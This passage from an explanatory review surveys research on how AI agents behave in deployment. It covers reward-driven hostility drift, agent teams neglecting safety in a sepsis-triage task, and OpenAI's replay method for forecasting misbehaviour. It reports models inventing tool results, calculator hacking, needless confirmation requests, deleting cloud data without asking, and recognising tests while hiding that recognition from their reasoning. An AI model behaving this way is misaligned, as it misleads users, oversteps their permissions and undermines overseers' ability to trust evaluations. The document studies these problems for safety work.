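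In an invented example, the agent's first post scores 1 out of 10 for hostility and gets 200 replies. Each extra point of hostility brings 50 more replies, and the most successful rewrite in each round is one point more hostile than the last. The sixth post then scores 6 and gets 450 replies, which counts as an improvement because replies are the agent's only measure of success.

A developer could ask the same model for posts on 10,000 stored topics and find an average hostility of 1, because every post would be a first post. The stored prompts don't include the agent's earlier posts or the public's response to them.

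This loop is faster than one that works through retraining, because the model's parameters stay the same and only its input changes from round to round. To detect the problem, a developer would have to run the whole loop for as many rounds as the agent will run in use, and score hostility in each round. The test would also need a real or simulated audience that rewards hostility about as much as the public does.

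### Teams of agents with one goal

An agent's surroundings also include other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed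 within $1,000 could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its gap on another. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

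Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder assigned one part of the sepsis program may never run the whole program, or may see that it misses patients and treat the problem as somebody else's job. Developers usually want an agent to stick to its assigned part.

To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. On average across the five models, single agents caught a share of sepsis cases 24 percentage points higher than teams did. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

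This evidence is only suggestive. The model had each run's outcome when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well in the news task.

The remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received them.

| Change to the team | Increase in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
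|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Combining the lead with the specification was the only remedy that worked reliably across models in the sepsis task. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work for safety. These failures support the explanation, because the agents had plenty of reminders about safety but no single agent was in charge of it. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

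### Agents that serve different people

An agent may also share a resource with agents that work for other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four settings.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
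|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person in the group had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators followed the request about twice as often as teams did.

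The causes varied by task. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic task, when details about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so lack of information was often not the problem. In the group bookings, another agent had usually sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

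The best remedy depended on the cause. For group bookings, the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts. With no changes, 46% succeeded the second time. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference (47%), but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. A lead agent helped much more with the computing budget. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

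Three extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the Opus 5 team's success in the clinic to 95.3%. That is higher than the coordinator's score, but the coordinator did not get those instructions.

Agents built on the same model can also get in each other's way by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. When all nine Gemini agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, one group in 24 completed every job. When the researchers dealt out the same prompts so that each agent in a group saw a different number, 13 groups did. Individual choices were almost identical overall, with 142 of 216 requests going to one option in the first case and 144 in the second. Testing the agents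 one at a time would therefore have revealed almost no difference. (The numbers had no effect on another model, Haiku, which always chose the same option.)

People's choices may be more varied than AI agents' choices. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that agents given the same warning kept responding in a way that lengthened everyone's journey. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey time of less than an hour, but no agent did.

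### What real use has shown so far

The team studies are all simulations, and evidence from real use consists mostly of incidents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three Claude agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Paliskara and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a "turf war". Anthropic expects agents to meet more often in real use but says it is still very uncertain what this will look like at scale.

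Paliskara and colleagues also mention a real case in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. That is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but an agent working alone might have behaved just as badly. A list of incidents also doesn't show how much the agents were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

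### Whether testing the model is enough

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that no test of a model by itself can establish how it will behave in use. They write behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on its first reply, while the other makes it ask about allergies and current medicines first. The clinics give different advice, but a test of M alone would give them the same score.

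The argument is logically correct, but it doesn't show how much S and C matter. The paper offers some evidence from 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Srinivasan and colleagues' results are more striking, because changing only the organisation around Mythos Preview moved its safety score by 59 points in one task and 3 in another.

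The strongest objection is that companies already measure their live systems through A/B tests and usage records, so they don't need to infer anything from tests of the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that these figures mostly show whether the system meets the company's goals, and may miss whether users can check what it tells them. OpenAI's April 2025 update supports this, because the live test favoured a model that flattered people. Companies could choose better outcomes to measure, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that standardising their current measurements would be useful. But live measurement finds a failure only after it has affected somebody. That may be acceptable for a restaurant booking, but a program that decides who gets treated for sepsis needs a test of the whole system before any patient depends on it.

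## OpenAI's attempt to forecast misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

Most pre-launch tests of language models use prompts that were written for the test or chosen because they were difficult. These tests can show which of two models misbehaves more on those prompts, but not how often either will misbehave in ordinary use. A company whose chatbot already has users can replay their conversations to see how its next model would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real conversations after launch.

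### The five steps

1. *Sample.* Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. *Regenerate.* Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. *Audit.* Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Forecast.* Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
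5. *Check.* After launch, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show a given misbehaviour in real use by measuring how often it did so when replying in conversations taken from an earlier model, GPT-5.2. In the terms of performative prediction, this replay tests the new model on the distribution of conversations that the old model brought about. The forecast will be wrong if the new model changes what people ask, or if the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use.

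### Data and timing

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason in writing before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven mostly covered content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine mostly covered deception or evasion, such as inventing search results.

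The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample excluded temporary chats, chats with attached files, and conversations from OpenAI staff, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and software that outside developers had built on the models. The results therefore describe personal chats much better than paid work.

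The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the launch. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the launch but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

### Whether a problem would grow or shrink

Knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more common helps in deciding whether to launch a model. Williams and colleagues compared a replay using each new model with a replay using the one before it. They then compared the results with those from OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 categories, so three launches gave 27 comparisons.

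In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

The replay's lead over the hard prompts rests on only five of the 13 comparisons. The two methods disagreed in those five, all concerning extremism or violent crime, and the replay was right each time. Three were about extremism, where the hard prompts had produced no violations from any model and so gave no prediction. A developer also can't know before launch which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

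### Forecasts of the rates themselves

The replay also gives a predicted rate of misbehaviour, which can be compared with the real rate. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
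| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of false statements about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted it almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that the median forecast across the three launches was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

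Across all 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 2 to 4 the same as one from 200 to 400. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The two forecasts also have about the same median error.

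Williams and colleagues had registered the harder comparison in advance, predicting that the replay would beat this forecast of no change. They scored both by

$$-\big[\,q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

where p is the forecast rate and q the real one. The score is lowest when p equals q. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To see whether chance could explain the average, the researchers swapped the two methods' scores in every possible combination of categories. About 66% of the combinations favoured the replay at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66), so the prediction failed.

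Three categories largely determine the average, so this result doesn't show that the replay is worthless. The scoring rule penalises a twofold error about a hundred times as heavily when a problem's rate is 200 as when it is 2. The replay lost heavily on doubtful facts and calculator hacking. Its gain on false statements about tools roughly offset its loss on doubtful facts, and the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

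The replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories. A fairer test is how often forecasts of a large change were right, since a developer has only the forecast before launch. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and five of those had the direction right. The other three forecast falls in harassment, doubtful facts and calculator hacking, but all three rose.

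The replay estimated the rate more accurately than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The hard prompts were also a weak baseline, because the researchers converted scores into rates using a two-parameter line fitted to only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the line gave a rate of 0.7 and the replay gave 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4.

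The team deserves credit for its corrections, since both made its method look worse. The second fixed a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2 (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the forecast of no change look less accurate than it was. Before the corrections, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.006.

### The miss on calculator hacking

A model is *calculator hacking* when it uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI first found this in GPT-5.1. From the replay, OpenAI forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. By that forecast the problem should have almost disappeared, but it more than tripled. Chance can't explain a gap this wide, because at the real rate 100,000 replies would almost never contain only one or two cases.

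To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran a third measurement after launch, in which GPT-5.4 replied in its *own* users' conversations. This splits the error in two:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares a replay with real use, keeping the model and the source of the conversations the same, so it measures how unrealistic the test environment is. The second compares replays of the same model in old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changing the conversations. The two can offset each other. If an unrealistic environment doubled a rate and the older conversations halved it, the forecast would be exactly right.

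The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replay ran on different software from the live service. They have since fixed this. A behaviour that depends on a browser seems especially likely to change when the software around the model changes.

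If that is right, the biggest errors are engineering problems, and the mechanisms that affected lenders and employers played a smaller part. But all these models were closely related and released within about seven months, and the check covered only the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's launch, too short a period for most users to learn new habits. A factor of 2.5 also matters, since most rates changed by less than that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

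The real rates also changed while a model was in use, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing the chatbot's standing instructions, which no replay of the original version could predict. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period themselves.

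### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast can cover only the problems on the list, which is why the third step matters. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over these four releases. The audit found it in a replay of GPT-5.1, so running the audit before that launch would have warned OpenAI. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the fault was fairly common.

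An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, and the researchers calculated how common an undetected fault could still be. They assumed that the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A fault with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption is strong, because an audit can miss all ten examples of a subtle deception.

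### Whether models recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is testing it will pass tests before launch and misbehave afterwards. Real conversations should give it fewer clues that it is being tested. To check, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays and with ordinary tests, using three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. The other two were based on signs in the model's written reasoning that it thought it was being tested.

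| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The judge seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

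These figures show that a model could easily tell the ordinary tests from real use, but not that it behaves differently as a result. The judge had to answer a direct question about a finished transcript, and a model at work may never consider that question. The model's reasoning gives some evidence that its behaviour is affected. A monitor rated how much thoughts about grading or oversight had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. But these ratings depend on an AI's interpretation of what another AI wrote, and a model can act on a suspicion that it never writes down.

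Equal rates for real and replayed conversations also don't prove that the two are indistinguishable. Nobody asked the judge to tell them apart, and a judge told what to look for might succeed. In this test, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. In a true forecast, those replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

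The choice of tests also widened the contrast, because it included mathematics exams, which are supposed to look like exams. OpenAI notes that many of its own safety tests already use real conversations and don't have this problem.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the reply is mostly text. A coding task is harder to replay because the agent may edit files, call other services and react to the results, perhaps hundreds of times. The files have usually changed since the original task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

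Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run harmless commands on the copy and return the real results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using only tasks whose code they could recover.

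To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%, but so would any simulation if the judge were guessing. The researchers guarded against this by improving the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. Misbehaviour rates are better evidence of realism than the judge's choices, and when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, the simulated rates were close to the real ones.

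### What outsiders can do with public conversations

OpenAI's conversations are private, so other researchers can't repeat the forecasts. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected them by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

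The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking, but not enough to justify overruling a developer's own figures.

Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders for deception relied on. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. The study didn't test the approach on other companies' models. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

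### What a replay leaves out

Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show errors that build up over a long exchange. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. That is some reassurance about the categories Williams and colleagues tracked, but a problem that takes weeks to appear, such as a user growing dependent on the chatbot, would need a different test.

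The past conversations don't show how users would react to the new model, because those users were talking to the old one. They might ask a better model for riskier things, or trust its answers more.

Replaying past conversations should work best for small upgrades and worst for launches that add a new tool, which is when developers most need a warning. For example, conversations from before a chatbot could book travel contain few requests to book it.

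The same AI grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate after launch. If it misses half of all hateful replies, it will do so both before and after launch, and the forecast will look accurate although both figures are half what they should be. A flagged reply also doesn't show that anyone came to harm. The graders check only for listed problems, and the list doesn't include flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI could add it, since the method works for any behaviour a grader can recognise.

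OpenAI says replaying past conversations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying one million has less than a 10% chance of producing even one. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose the failure occurs only in conversations about one dangerous subject, which make up one in every 1,000. It then occurs in one in 10,000 of those, so replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer has correctly guessed which conversations are risky, so the researchers want replays to supplement, not replace, tests in which experts try to provoke the worst behaviour.

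### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since published forecasts in several of its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany its models. For example, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment, before counting other safeguards. It described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

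OpenAI never properly checked those forecasts. In the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it explained that it had changed the replay software so much that the GPT-5.5 forecasts could no longer be compared with the real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. The simplest way would be to keep the old software and graders running until the comparison is done, so that improving the method doesn't prevent OpenAI from checking its earlier forecasts.

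The same system card reports how closely the replay matched real use. When GPT-5.5 replied in its own users' conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. Several errors in the second group were too large to be noise. These figures measure only the effect of the test environment, not the effect of changed conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad replies about mental health. It called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many categories, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

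One of OpenAI's forecasts for coding agents came true. After replaying employees' tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company predicted that the model would more often take severe actions, which are actions a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size. The company gave no figures for the comparison, and the forecast was easier because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of the model.

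A harder test was misleading about another release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports long conversations in which simulated users tried to provoke bad replies about self-harm. The new version of Sol gave safe replies 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. In live experiments, however, OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies, and it said it would investigate the disparity. The card lists no deployment simulation, which might have helped to explain it.

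OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. Monitors flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. The replayed tasks were therefore less convincing than the replayed chats had been with GPT-5.2. The simulated tools may be partly responsible, since a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one picked the simulated run as real only 42.6% of the time.

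OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour by dropping every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Suspicions that Astra left out of its written reasoning could still explain the difference, and OpenAI's own tests found Astra better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Comparing the two models' rates of severe flags in real coding work, with the same monitor and similar tasks, would be a better test of the forecast.
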